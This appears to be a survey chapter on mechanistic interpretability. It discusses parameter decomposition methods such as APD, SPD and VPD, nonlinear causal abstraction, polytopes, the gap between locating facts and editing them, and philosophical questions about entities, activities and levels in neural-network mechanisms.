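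DAS assumes that a variable occupies a flat subspace, but causal abstraction does not require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it if researchers may first transform the activations with any reversible function, however complicated. The main assumptions are that each layer's activation still identifies the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that produces it.

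Roughly, the proof works because the activation identifies the input. A flexible enough transformation can therefore compute the algorithm's output after an intervention itself, then select an activation that makes the network produce that output.

The problem also affects networks that cannot do the task, which makes it worse in practice than the theorem suggests. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on the task with two names, using an algorithm with a variable for the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. Linear maps came close to this accuracy only on trained models.

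Nonlinear maps can also remove evidence about where variables are located. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, linear maps worked well in the first layers but much less well in the third, which suggests that the variables are easiest to change in the early layers. Nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer, so their results give no reason to prefer one layer over another.

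The theorem does not apply if the map is limited to rotations, but that limit is itself an assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues recommend it when there is reason to believe the features are linear, and otherwise see no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so they too may add something the model lacks.

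High interchange accuracy is more informative when the subspace is small. A subspace as large as the layer gives perfect interchanges trivially, because swapping it replaces the whole activation. Feucht and colleagues usually got their best results with the largest subspaces they tried, which had 8 or 16 dimensions.

A curved feature requires a nonlinear map only if no small flat subspace contains it. The character-counting curve lies in a flat subspace of six dimensions, so Gurnee and colleagues could patch it with ordinary linear operations. The curve describes which points in that subspace the model uses. Nonlinear maps need stricter tests. When Sutter and colleagues tested their nonlinear map on names that were not in its training data, it failed. Another good check is to test the same kind of map on an untrained network, since any success there must come largely from the map.

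## Components of the weights as parts

Instead of dividing up a network's activations, researchers can divide up the weights that produce them. In parameter decomposition, they treat all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and write it as a sum of vectors of the same length, called parameter components:

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_C

### Four requirements

There are endless ways to write a vector as a sum, so researchers need further conditions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use four:

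1. The components add up to the network's weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output on that input unchanged.
4. Each component is simple. Otherwise the whole network could count as a single component.

For example, the matrix that stores French, dogs and chess in two dimensions has one column for each feature:

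| | French | Dogs | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dimension | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second dimension | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

The natural components are three matrices that add up to the original, each keeping one of its columns and having zeros elsewhere. If a text is in French and mentions neither dogs nor chess, the other two matrices only multiply zeros, so removing one or both does not change the output. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split up a matrix, could not find these three components because it gives at most two pieces for a matrix with two rows.

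The third requirement excludes decompositions that only look right. Suppose a researcher invents one component for each text in the training data, built to give the right output on that text alone, and adds a last component that makes the total equal the network's weights. Each text then needs only one component, and removing all the others at once leaves the output unchanged. This decomposition is a lookup table and doesn't show how the network computes its outputs. It fails the third requirement because removing only some of the unneeded components would usually ruin the output.

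### The first method and its toy models

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It starts with a set of components that are each as large as the whole network, and repeats three steps:

1. Run the network on some inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each component influences the output.
2. Add up only the most influential components and run the network with those weights. The researcher chooses how many to keep, a number called k.
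3. Adjust the components so that this output moves closer to the original one, all the components together add up to the original weights, and the active components have low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output.

The researchers tested APD on small networks for which they thought they knew the correct components. In a network that stored 40 features in 10 dimensions, they expected the components to match the columns of the weight matrix. The components APD found pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, but were about 6% too short.

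A harder test used the network with 50 neurons and 100 rare features from the dispute over compressed computation. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, although the functions shared neurons. Removing half of the components barely changed the output if the components for the active features were kept, but changed it greatly if they were removed. Some components also helped compute a second function. When the researchers split the 50 neurons between two layers, individual components spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions.

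### Random masks

APD was impractical for larger networks. Every component took as much memory as the network itself, the results depended heavily on k, and gradients can be poor estimates of a component's influence. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all three problems with a method called SPD.

SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, a full component needs about 2.4 million numbers, while a rank-one subcomponent needs 3,840. SPD trains a separate function to predict how important each subcomponent is on each input, instead of fixing k. It shrinks the unimportant ones by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. Subcomponents that are always important together can later be grouped into a larger component.

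In the networks that store features, SPD recovered the columns' directions almost perfectly and their lengths to within about 1%. SPD was also tested with an added layer that passes its two inputs on unchanged. A transcoder with a large dictionary could split this layer's work among more and more specialised latents. SPD used only two of its 20 available subcomponents, the smallest number that can add up to the layer's matrix. APD failed on this network. SPD also worked on a network with three MLP layers, while APD had struggled with more than two.

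SPD contradicted one of APD's results. APD split the output matrix of the 50-neuron network into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that the network used together on almost every input, which amounts to one component of rank 50. The researchers attribute APD's answer to a badly chosen k. But they did not know in advance which answer was right, and Bhagat and colleagues dispute that this network computes more functions than it has neurons. The networks that only store features are therefore better evidence that the method works.

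### Adversarial masks

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues' method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents. It writes each weight matrix as

W = Δ + Σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ.

Given an activation vector x, subcomponent i outputs uᵢ multiplied by the dot product vᵢ · x. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Δ is the difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original matrix. Training keeps it small, and the method always treats it as unnecessary.

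Each subcomponent has a causal importance gᵢ between 0 and 1 at every token. This sets the range of its mask, the number that multiplies it during a test:

mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)rᵢ

Here rᵢ can be anything from 0 to 1. If gᵢ is 1, the mask has to be 1, so the subcomponent stays. If gᵢ is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and the output should not change.

SPD picks each rᵢ at random. VPD also searches for the values that increase the error most, by adjusting them repeatedly. This is a stricter test because the effects of different subcomponents can mostly cancel under random masks. For example, suppose 100 subcomponents judged unimportant affect a logit, 50 by +0.1 and 50 by −0.1. Removing all of them leaves the logit unchanged, and random masks typically change it by only about 0.3. VPD's search can find a mask that keeps the 50 positive ones and removes the rest, which changes the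 logit by 5.

Training minimizes the sum of five terms:

½D_adv + ½D_rand + a Σᵢ gᵢᵖ + b Σᵢ gᵢᵖ log₂(1 + nᵢ) + c|Δ|²

D_adv and D_rand are the KL divergences from the original model's predictions when the masks are adversarial and random, respectively. The third term penalizes importance, so that the model needs few subcomponents at each token. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the term becomes closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

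The fourth term encourages simplicity. In it, nᵢ is the total of gᵢᵖ over the tokens in a training batch. A rank-one matrix can still combine two unrelated jobs, for example one when vᵢ · x is positive and another when it is negative. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 at 1,000 tokens adds 1,000 × log₂ 1,001, or about 9,970, to the fourth term. Splitting it into two subcomponents, each with an importance of 1 at 500 of those tokens, reduces this to about 8,970 and leaves the third term unchanged.

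A separate transformer predicts the importance values from the model's activations. Its listed dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the language model in the main experiment. The subcomponents are simple, but a large network that nobody has explained determines which ones count as important on a given input.

### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. The model needed an average of 205 at each token, or 2.1% of the live ones.

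The next table shows how well the model predicts text under different masks, without Δ. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7%, and a loss of 2.94 to 5.3%. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
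|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents together reproduce the model almost exactly. Keeping only the important ones still gives reasonable predictions but loses most of what the model learned in the last 88% of its training. For comparison, in an earlier study, replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents recovered the equivalent of 10% of training.

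Most subcomponents have a recognisable theme, such as coordinating conjunctions or punctuation. In a test where a language model had to pick out the example that did not belong with the others, subcomponents scored about as well as transcoder latents, provided the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

VPD also seems to avoid the splitting that affects sparse dictionaries. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many subcomponents available, each run used between 6,500 and 7,000, counting those active at least once in a million tokens. The number of live transcoder latents, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The third requirement explains the difference. If VPD split one subcomponent into many narrow copies and marked only one as important, random or adversarial masks would switch on the other copies too,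 and the output would be too large.

Although the number of parts is stable, the parts themselves differ between runs. The researchers matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart across runs with different random seeds. The average cosine similarity was 0.28 for whole subcomponents and about 0.5 for their u and v vectors taken separately. For transcoders trained in the usual way, it was 0.81 with one transcoder per layer and 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions.

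### Attention computations across heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but a subcomponent of an attention matrix can span every head in its layer. Of the two matrices that set a head's attention proportions, the query matrix acts on the token that receives information and the key matrix acts on the token that might supply it. VPD splits both, so the attention score is a sum over pairs of subcomponents. If x and y are the activations at the two tokens, a query subcomponent q and a key subcomponent k contribute

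(v_q · x)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · y).

The middle factor differs between heads and depends on the distance between the tokens. For example, if the outer factors are 2 and 3 and the middle factor is 0.5 in one head and 0.2 in another, the same pair adds 3 to the first head's score and 1.2 to the second's.

Many language models have a "previous token head", which mostly attends to the token just before the current one. The clearest example in this model is in the second layer. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one pair of subcomponents produces much of this behaviour, in that head and in others. Both subcomponents are important on more than 96% of tokens, and they interact most strongly at short distances. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating most of the other query subcomponents had very little effect. A researcher who treated heads as the parts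 would have found the previous token head but might have missed the same operation in neighbouring heads.

### The princess's crown

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the subcomponents responsible, the researchers kept the decomposition fixed and searched for new importance values that would keep "her" likely with as few subcomponents as possible. The search kept six subcomponents when "her" only had to stay likely with all the others removed, and 150 when it also had to stay likely under random and adversarial masks.

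The six subcomponents form two simple pathways. Four carry the information that a princess is female, through the first layer's MLP and the last layer's attention. The other two respond to the verb "lost" in the third layer's MLP and promote pronouns. The same six also produce "her" after "The lady lost". Ablating the last subcomponent in the first pathway changed the full model's top answer to "his", which supports part of this account.

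The table gives the probability of "her" when the researchers kept each set and treated everything else in different ways.

| Subcomponents kept | Others removed | Others at random strengths | Others set by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer if nothing else in the model is active. In the full model, other subcomponents promote other words, and the six cannot outweigh them unless the parts that normally counteract them are also active. Testing with random masks does not reveal this. A third search, which used random masks but no adversary, kept 14 subcomponents, and the probability of "her" still fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks.

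The set of 150 is also an incomplete account. It makes the model give "her" nearly all the probability, while the original model gives other words a combined probability of 41%. The search rewarded a high probability for the correct word rather than a match with the original predictions.

A second case shows that the simpler test can miss parts the model needs. After an opening angle bracket and two letters separated by a comma, the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing five attention subcomponents from the full model reduced this to 0.015. The same five were then removed from a set of 158 subcomponents found with adversarial pruning. In the simpler test, which removes everything outside the set, the probability stayed at almost 1, as if the five were unnecessary. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the result in the full model.

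This matters for other claims about circuits because most researchers fix everything outside a circuit at one value, as Arora and colleagues and Gao and colleagues did. A circuit can be sufficient to produce a behaviour under such a test even if it leaves out most of the parts that determine whether the full model produces that behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the problem to affect much circuit research, but they did not run their adversarial test on circuits from other studies.

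The adversarial test can also be too strict. In the earlier example of 100 small effects, the adversary changes the logit by 5 using a combination that might never matter in practice. If those effects are random interference from superposition, calling all 100 subcomponents important would make the explanation longer without making it much more accurate. The researchers partly avoid this by making the adversary use the same masks on many texts at once, so it has to find recurring weaknesses. They have no principled rule for how much robustness to require.

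### How far the decomposition holds

VPD's robustness is still limited. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions is 0.83 with 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.8 with 80 steps, and 40 with 320 steps, by which point the predictions bear no useful relation to the original ones. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents still matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether explanations of single inputs can yet be combined into an explanation of the whole model.

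Some subcomponents are also polysemantic. One of the six in the princess case is active on female names and sentences about women, but also on scientific text. The grouping of subcomponents into larger components is even less developed. Subcomponents are grouped only if they are important at the same token, so the grouping would miss a mechanism whose parts act at different tokens, as the query and key sides of an attention computation often do.

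How VPD compares with transcoders depends on the transcoders' training objective. When the researchers replaced all four MLPs, VPD gave better predictions than ordinary transcoders with the same number of active parts. But ordinary transcoders are trained on each layer's output, while VPD is trained on the model's final predictions. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD's general advantage disappeared, and the best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

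Those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained for. When transcoders trained on the original model's activations received activations containing errors from earlier layers, the loss rose by about 3, while VPD's results barely changed. This suggests that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for particular errors instead of reproducing each layer's computation.

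Subcomponents can also be used to edit a model. Bushnaq and colleagues found one that is active on the first character of emoticons and changed its u vector to make the model complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better balance between the intended change and side effects. They chose this task because the model had several subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so other edits may be harder.

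All these results come from one small model, and the method needs careful tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a targeted version that would decompose a model only for a chosen kind of text. This version would find fewer parts and use less compute, which might make the method practical for larger models, but they leave it for future work.

### Sparse factors

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, use a method that takes less compute and needs no separate network to predict importance. They approximate a weight matrix as a product of two matrices, W ≈ AB, whose entries are mostly zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit, which reads from the coordinates where the column is nonzero and writes to those where the row is nonzero. This selects for parts with few connections, instead of the rarely needed parts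 that VPD selects for.

The method fits the two matrices by minimizing the average of |hW − hAB|² over a sample of activations h, with a limit on the number of nonzero entries. When the two matrices replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, a few thousand tokens of text were enough to reach a low error, compared with about a million for a transcoder. On four standard tasks, circuits built with this method had far fewer connections than circuits of equal performance built with the transcoder or a modified version of VPD. The same pattern held for one matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters.

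Counting connections favours a method that limits them directly. The units also do not add up exactly to the original weights. At the sparser of the two main settings, the difference was about 40% of the matrix's size. Errors accumulated when Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. They had to retrain the nonzero entries to reduce the loss from 3.90 to 3.44, so the retrained units are parts of a slightly different model.

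Yan and colleagues also tested VPD independently. With its original training objective, VPD never matched GPT-2's predictions closely enough for the circuit comparison, so they used a version that reconstructs the matrix's output instead. This suggests that VPD may not transfer easily to new models, although the test covered a single matrix and VPD is sensitive to its settings. They tested their own circuits by fixing units at their average values or at zero, so it is unknown whether those circuits would hold up under adversarially chosen ablations.

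### Single weights

Individual weights are the smallest possible parts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules as small programs, such as "the token is one of these numbers" or "the previous token is a quotation mark".

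To score a rule, the researchers removed the weight, then restored it only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.001 above its original value, that recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 0.008 above its original value, that recovers 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A rule passed if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of all tokens.

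The researchers report that 12 to 31% of the weights in sparse transformers have a short description of this kind, depending on how strict the test is. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the rule, on one new sample of text, and reliably across ten new samples.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model of code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
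| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia 70M, a dense model | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two models of simple stories have the same architecture, so the difference between them comes from sparse training. Weights with a large effect on the loss were the easiest to describe, and about a quarter of these weights in the sparse models passed the strictest test. Each description is a rule for when a weight matters, but it doesn't cover what the weight contributes, so it is only part of an explanation. Hardly any single weights in the dense models passed reliably, which is a reason to look for larger components in those models.

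## Whether the parts are activations or weights

Neurons, directions and subspaces divide up a network's activations, while parameter components divide up its weights. A mechanism consists of entities and activities, so a researcher who describes one has to decide whether its entities are the activations or the weights.

### Entities, activities and rival terms

Machamer and colleagues hold that a mechanism's activities are as real as its entities and do not reduce to them. When penicillin cures pneumonia, in their view, the cause is what the penicillin does. They also deny that a list of entities and their capacities is enough, because we learn that aspirin can relieve headaches only by finding that it does.

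Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, contrasts this dualism with Glennan's early view, which has only parts and their properties. In Glennan's "interactions", a change in one part's properties brings about a change in another's. Dualists object that this leaves out how one change brings about the next, and one reply is that scientists have to discover this in the laboratory. Bechtel writes of parts and "operations", but does not tie the word to any metaphysical claim.

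Kaiser's own criteria are easier to apply to a network. An entity persists and is wholly present at each moment, while an activity is spread out over time and has to actually happen. An entity belongs to a mechanism only if it takes part, even passively, in some activity while the mechanism runs, so an unused capacity is not a component.

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the distinction between entities and activities to networks that classify images. His activities include the ReLU and convolution, which slides a filter (a small grid of weights) across the image and multiplies the weights by the values they cover. His entities include both neurons, whose activations change with the image, and filters, whose weights do not.

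### Two readings

On one reading, activations are the entities and weights determine how they act on one another. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), for example, defines circuits as features linked by weights. An activation lasts for only one input, so the entity has to be the neuron or direction, and the activation is its current property. This fits Glennan's terms, since a change in one neuron's activation changes another's.

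On the other reading, weights are the lasting parts and activations are what those parts do on a particular occasion. O'Brien and Opie (2005), in *How do connectionist networks compute?*, argue for something close to this. They object to the usual account, in which a network computes by transforming patterns of activation, because they say the patterns in the hidden layer are "the products, not the source, of processing".

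In an experiment meant to show that weights can carry content, small networks were trained to classify colours from the amount of light a surface reflects at 61 wavelengths. In a typical network with three hidden units, the units' incoming weights resembled the average spectra of the red, green and blue examples, one colour per unit. Each unit takes the dot product of its weights and the input, so it works as a filter for its colour. The task is very simple, and a filter shaped like the average example is an obvious solution to it.

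The philosopher William Ramsey objected in 1997 that a network's knowledge is superimposed on all its weights, so no particular weight stands for a particular step. O'Brien and Opie avoid this objection by treating all the weights into one unit as a single item. Parameter decomposition offers another reply, since the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed needed only about 2% of its live subcomponents on an average token.

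We can compare the two readings by asking which items persist, where they are, what researchers can change and what training changes.

Weights stay fixed from one input to the next while activations change. A neuron also persists, as a place where an activation value can appear. It is less clear whether a direction that combines several neurons persists, because the network does not store it separately. Such a direction matters to the computation only because some weights produce activation along it and others use that activation as input.

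An activation belongs to a particular layer and token, while a weight belongs to a particular matrix that the network uses at every token. On a ten-token prompt, one weight therefore takes part in ten multiplications. This fits the second reading well, because one entity can engage in the same activity many times.

Researchers can intervene on activations or weights. Patching an activation changes one computation, while editing a weight changes every later computation that uses it. The difference shrinks if researchers remove a weight at only one token, as Bushnaq and colleagues do with their masks, because this amounts to subtracting the weight's contribution from the activations at that token.

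Training changes the weights directly and the activations only as a result. Rabiza counts backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight affects the error, among a network's activities. However, backpropagation is part of the mechanism for learning, not the mechanism for answering a prompt.

On balance, weights fit Kaiser's description of entities better than activations do. But her criteria imply that a weight component that contributes nothing to the output on a given prompt is part of the network but not part of the mechanism for that output. Researchers therefore need the activations to tell which weights belong to a given mechanism. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory argues against choosing a single kind of vehicle, and distinguishes the content stored in weights from the content of the activations that pass through them.

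### A rank-one matrix

For a simple enough operation, the two readings describe the same thing. Let v be (0.6, 0.8) and u be (1, −2). The matrix uvᵀ contains each number in u multiplied by each number in v, so its rows are (0.6, 0.8) and (−1.2, −1.6).

Given an activation x, this matrix returns u multiplied by v · x. If x is (3, 4), the dot product is 5 and the output is (5, −10). If x is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v, the output is zero. The matrix therefore reads the position along v and writes that amount along u.

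In a diagram based on the first reading, the directions v and u are nodes and the matrix is the arrow between them. In one based on the second, the matrix is a node, and arrows represent the activations that enter and leave it. If a later component reads along (1, 0), it receives (5, −10) · (1, 0) = 5 from the first component in both diagrams.

Training also produces matrices of this form. Suppose a weight matrix receives the activation x at one token, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. A step of gradient descent with step size η then changes the matrix by −ηgxᵀ. This change reads along x and writes along −g.

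However, a matrix does not determine which directions to use. The matrix that leaves every two-dimensional vector unchanged is the sum of two components, one that reads and writes along (1, 0) and another that reads and writes along (0, 1). It is also the sum of two components that read and write along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) respectively. Switching from activations to weights therefore does not by itself settle which parts are right.

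### Where the match breaks down

Removing a direction and removing a component have the same effect only if nothing else reads that direction. Suppose the full matrix is uvᵀ + R, where R is the rest of the matrix, and x is again (3, 4). Removing the component leaves an output of Rx. Removing the direction, by subtracting 5v from x, leaves Rx − 5Rv, which equals Rx only if Rv is zero. In superposition Rv will often be nonzero, because other components read along directions that overlap with v.

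One activation direction can correspond to several weight components. Two components in the same matrix that read exactly the same direction are one component, because uvᵀ + wvᵀ = (u + w)vᵀ, but components in different layers remain separate. If one layer writes along a direction in the residual stream and one component in each of three later layers reads it, removing the direction stops all three operations, while removing one of those components stops only its own operation.

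Nonlinearities cause a different problem. Suppose two neurons read the same value, r = v · x, along the direction v. The first subtracts a threshold of 2 from r, and the second subtracts a threshold of 6. Each then applies a ReLU and writes the result along its own direction, u₁ or u₂.

| Reading r | Active neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | None | 0 |
| 2 to 6 | First | (r − 2)u₁ |
| Above 6 | Both | (r − 2)u₁ + (r − 6)u₂ |

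If x is (3, 4), r is 5 and the output is 3u₁. Doubling x gives 8u₁ + 4u₂, which points in a different direction from 3u₁ if u₁ and u₂ point in different directions. The operation has changed even though the input direction and the weights have not. To predict the output, we need to know how far along v the activation lies as well as its direction.

### Regions of activation space

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed a unit that takes this into account, the polytope. The threshold of each ReLU neuron divides the space of activations in two with a flat boundary. Together, these boundaries cut the space into polytopes, regions within which the same neurons are always active. The example above has three, one for each row of the table.

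Inside a polytope, the network multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant. For the last row of the table, the matrix is (u₁ + u₂)vᵀ and the constant is −2u₁ − 6u₂. Directions therefore behave consistently inside each polytope, but may not across several. Neighbouring polytopes differ only in whether one neuron is on or off, so they usually transform activations in similar ways. Black and colleagues suggest that a feature might correspond to a group of nearby polytopes.

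A polytope is a set of possible activations, but weights and thresholds determine its boundaries, so this proposal does not fit neatly into either reading. A polytope is also more like a condition under which a given set of operations applies than like an entity.

Azhar (2014), in *Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks*, had already proposed that polytopes in the hidden layer's space carry content. He defined that content using mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and argued that this helps with the disjunction problem. If cows sometimes trigger a network's horse detector by mistake, a theory of content has to explain why the detector means "horse" and not "horse or cow".

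Black and colleagues tested their proposal on GPT-2 and InceptionV1, an image classifier, with mixed results:

- When they grouped activations in GPT-2 using only which neurons were on or off, the groups still had recognisable themes. But directions found by a standard method also mostly had one meaning each, even though they crossed many polytopes.
- In the image classifier, boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but grew in later layers, and it did not appear in an untrained network.
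- They expected that scaling an activation up or down would change the predicted class where boundaries were dense. When they scaled activations up, the class often changed in places with few boundaries. The densest boundaries were about halfway between the original activation and zero.

The number of polytopes also grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and *On polytopes* argues that listing them or understanding them as a whole is intractable. Black and colleagues are themselves unsure that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They had no way to break a polytope description into features that researchers could understand separately, so polytopes show where a description in terms of directions fails but do not yet replace it.

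### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. They tested whether finding where the model's activations carry a fact shows which weights to edit to change that fact, as it should if activations and weights were interchangeable descriptions of the same parts.

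They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and then restored the original MLP activations in five neighbouring layers. For this prompt, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5, because half of the lost probability would have been recovered.

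Hase and colleagues edited facts with ROME, a method that adds a rank-one matrix to the output matrix of one MLP. In the notation of the earlier example, v responds to the subject and u pushes the model towards a new, false answer. Earlier researchers had chosen which layer to edit by averaging tracing effects over many facts. Hase and colleagues instead checked whether the tracing effect for each fact predicted how well an edit to that fact worked.

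The tracing effect did not predict editing success. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between them was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages need careful interpretation because edits achieved over 96% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability in every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other measures of success, a second model and other editing methods. Across four editing methods and five editing tasks, including erasing a fact, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the correct answer on the same noisy prompt used for tracing.

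Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. Because every layer writes to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer can override information from others. For example, suppose three layers each add 2 to the logit of the correct answer. A new component in a fourth layer that adds 10 to the logit of a false answer will outweigh them without changing them. The edit's success shows that a component added to the fourth layer can change the answer, but not that the fact was originally stored there.

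Tracing could still have located the fact correctly despite the mismatch, because it identifies which activations carry information on a given prompt, while editing tests which weights can change the answer. But the mismatch does undermine the common practice of confirming a localization by editing the suggested place and observing the expected change. Researchers would also need to show that the same edit works less well elsewhere. Hase and colleagues compared only whole layers on short factual prompts, so smaller parts might give a closer match.

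Later work gives some reasons to expect the gap to remain. The 2026 proof about low-rank ablations shows that patching and deleting weights can have different effects, at least in a simplified block. Bushnaq and colleagues found with their emoticon subcomponent that even locating a part in the weights does not guarantee the best edit.

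## How far down a mechanistic explanation has to go

Every candidate part of a network is made of smaller things. A neuron has thousands of weights, and each weight takes part in a multiplication on a chip. A researcher who explains a behaviour with such parts must therefore decide whether to explain the parts too.

### Bottoming out

Biologists also have to decide how far down an explanation should go. Machamer and colleagues observe that explanations in a field "bottom out" in entities and activities that the field accepts as basic, or as unproblematic for its purposes. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and ions, and at activities such as fitting, bonding and diffusing. They rarely need the quantum-mechanical explanation of chemical bonds.

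Where a mechanistic explanation stops depends on what researchers are studying. Neurobiologists who study an animal's behaviour stop at a higher level than those who study the molecules in a nerve cell, and a field can change where it stops if a problem requires it.

An account that stops before the bottom level or has gaps between its stages is a "sketch". In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It included the energy source and the site in the cell, but nothing that could put a protein's amino acids in the right order. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs are also sketches, because their error terms mark inputs that nobody has explained.

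### Levels of mechanisms

In Craver's account of levels, one thing is at a lower level than another only if the first is a component of the second (Povich and Craver, *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*). For example, the opening of a sodium channel is a component of a nerve cell's depolarization, which is a component of signalling between cells. Size and scientific discipline do not determine levels, so the parts of a star and the parts of a starfish cannot be ranked on a single scale.

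Povich and Craver distinguish levels from different descriptions of the same thing. "The addition" and "the organized activity of all the neurons that perform it" can describe the same process, so neither is at a lower level than the other. Each of those neurons is at a lower level than the addition.

Some mechanisms have no intermediate levels. In a regular network of simple nodes, the nodes may not form any stable groups between the level of the whole network and that of the single node. Whether a trained neural network has working parts larger than a neuron is therefore an empirical question.

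There may also be a lowest level. Povich and Craver cite an argument that the levels of everyday mechanisms end where quantum effects begin, because objects below that point may not have definite locations or separate properties. That point varies from one phenomenon to another.

### One behaviour, level by level

The designers of a neural network specified every arithmetic operation in it, so researchers already know the lowest level of its mechanism and have to discover the levels above, whereas biologists had to discover the lowest-level parts of theirs. Feucht and colleagues' study of how Llama 3.1 8B handles months makes it possible to trace one behaviour most of the way down to the arithmetic.

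The model outputs "February" when asked which month comes six months after August. This input-output description also fits any other system that can count months, including a person with a calendar.

A circuit shows which steps lead to the answer. For example, to find the month six months after August, the MLP in layer 18 adds 6 and 8, and the model then converts 14 to February. This explanation is already less general than a description of the model's inputs and outputs, because it excludes a model that gets the same answer by moving six places around a circle of twelve months.

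The circuit does not specify how the model represents numbers so that it can add them. The relevant subspaces contain circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. The two angles add up to 504 degrees, which is 144 after subtracting a full turn. That is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. A model that used other periods could have the same circuit without these subspaces.

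To learn how the layer produces the sum, we have to look at its neurons. Feucht and colleagues found that 28 of them perform most of the addition. An account that names these neurons applies only to this trained model, because another model could divide the same addition among different neurons.

The weights explain why each neuron responds as it does. A neuron in this model has 12,288 weights, with 4,096 for each of its two weighted sums, g and u, and 4,096 for its output. Their exact values are not essential, because doubling the weights for u and halving the output weights leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. An explanation that relies on the exact values therefore excludes networks that behave identically.

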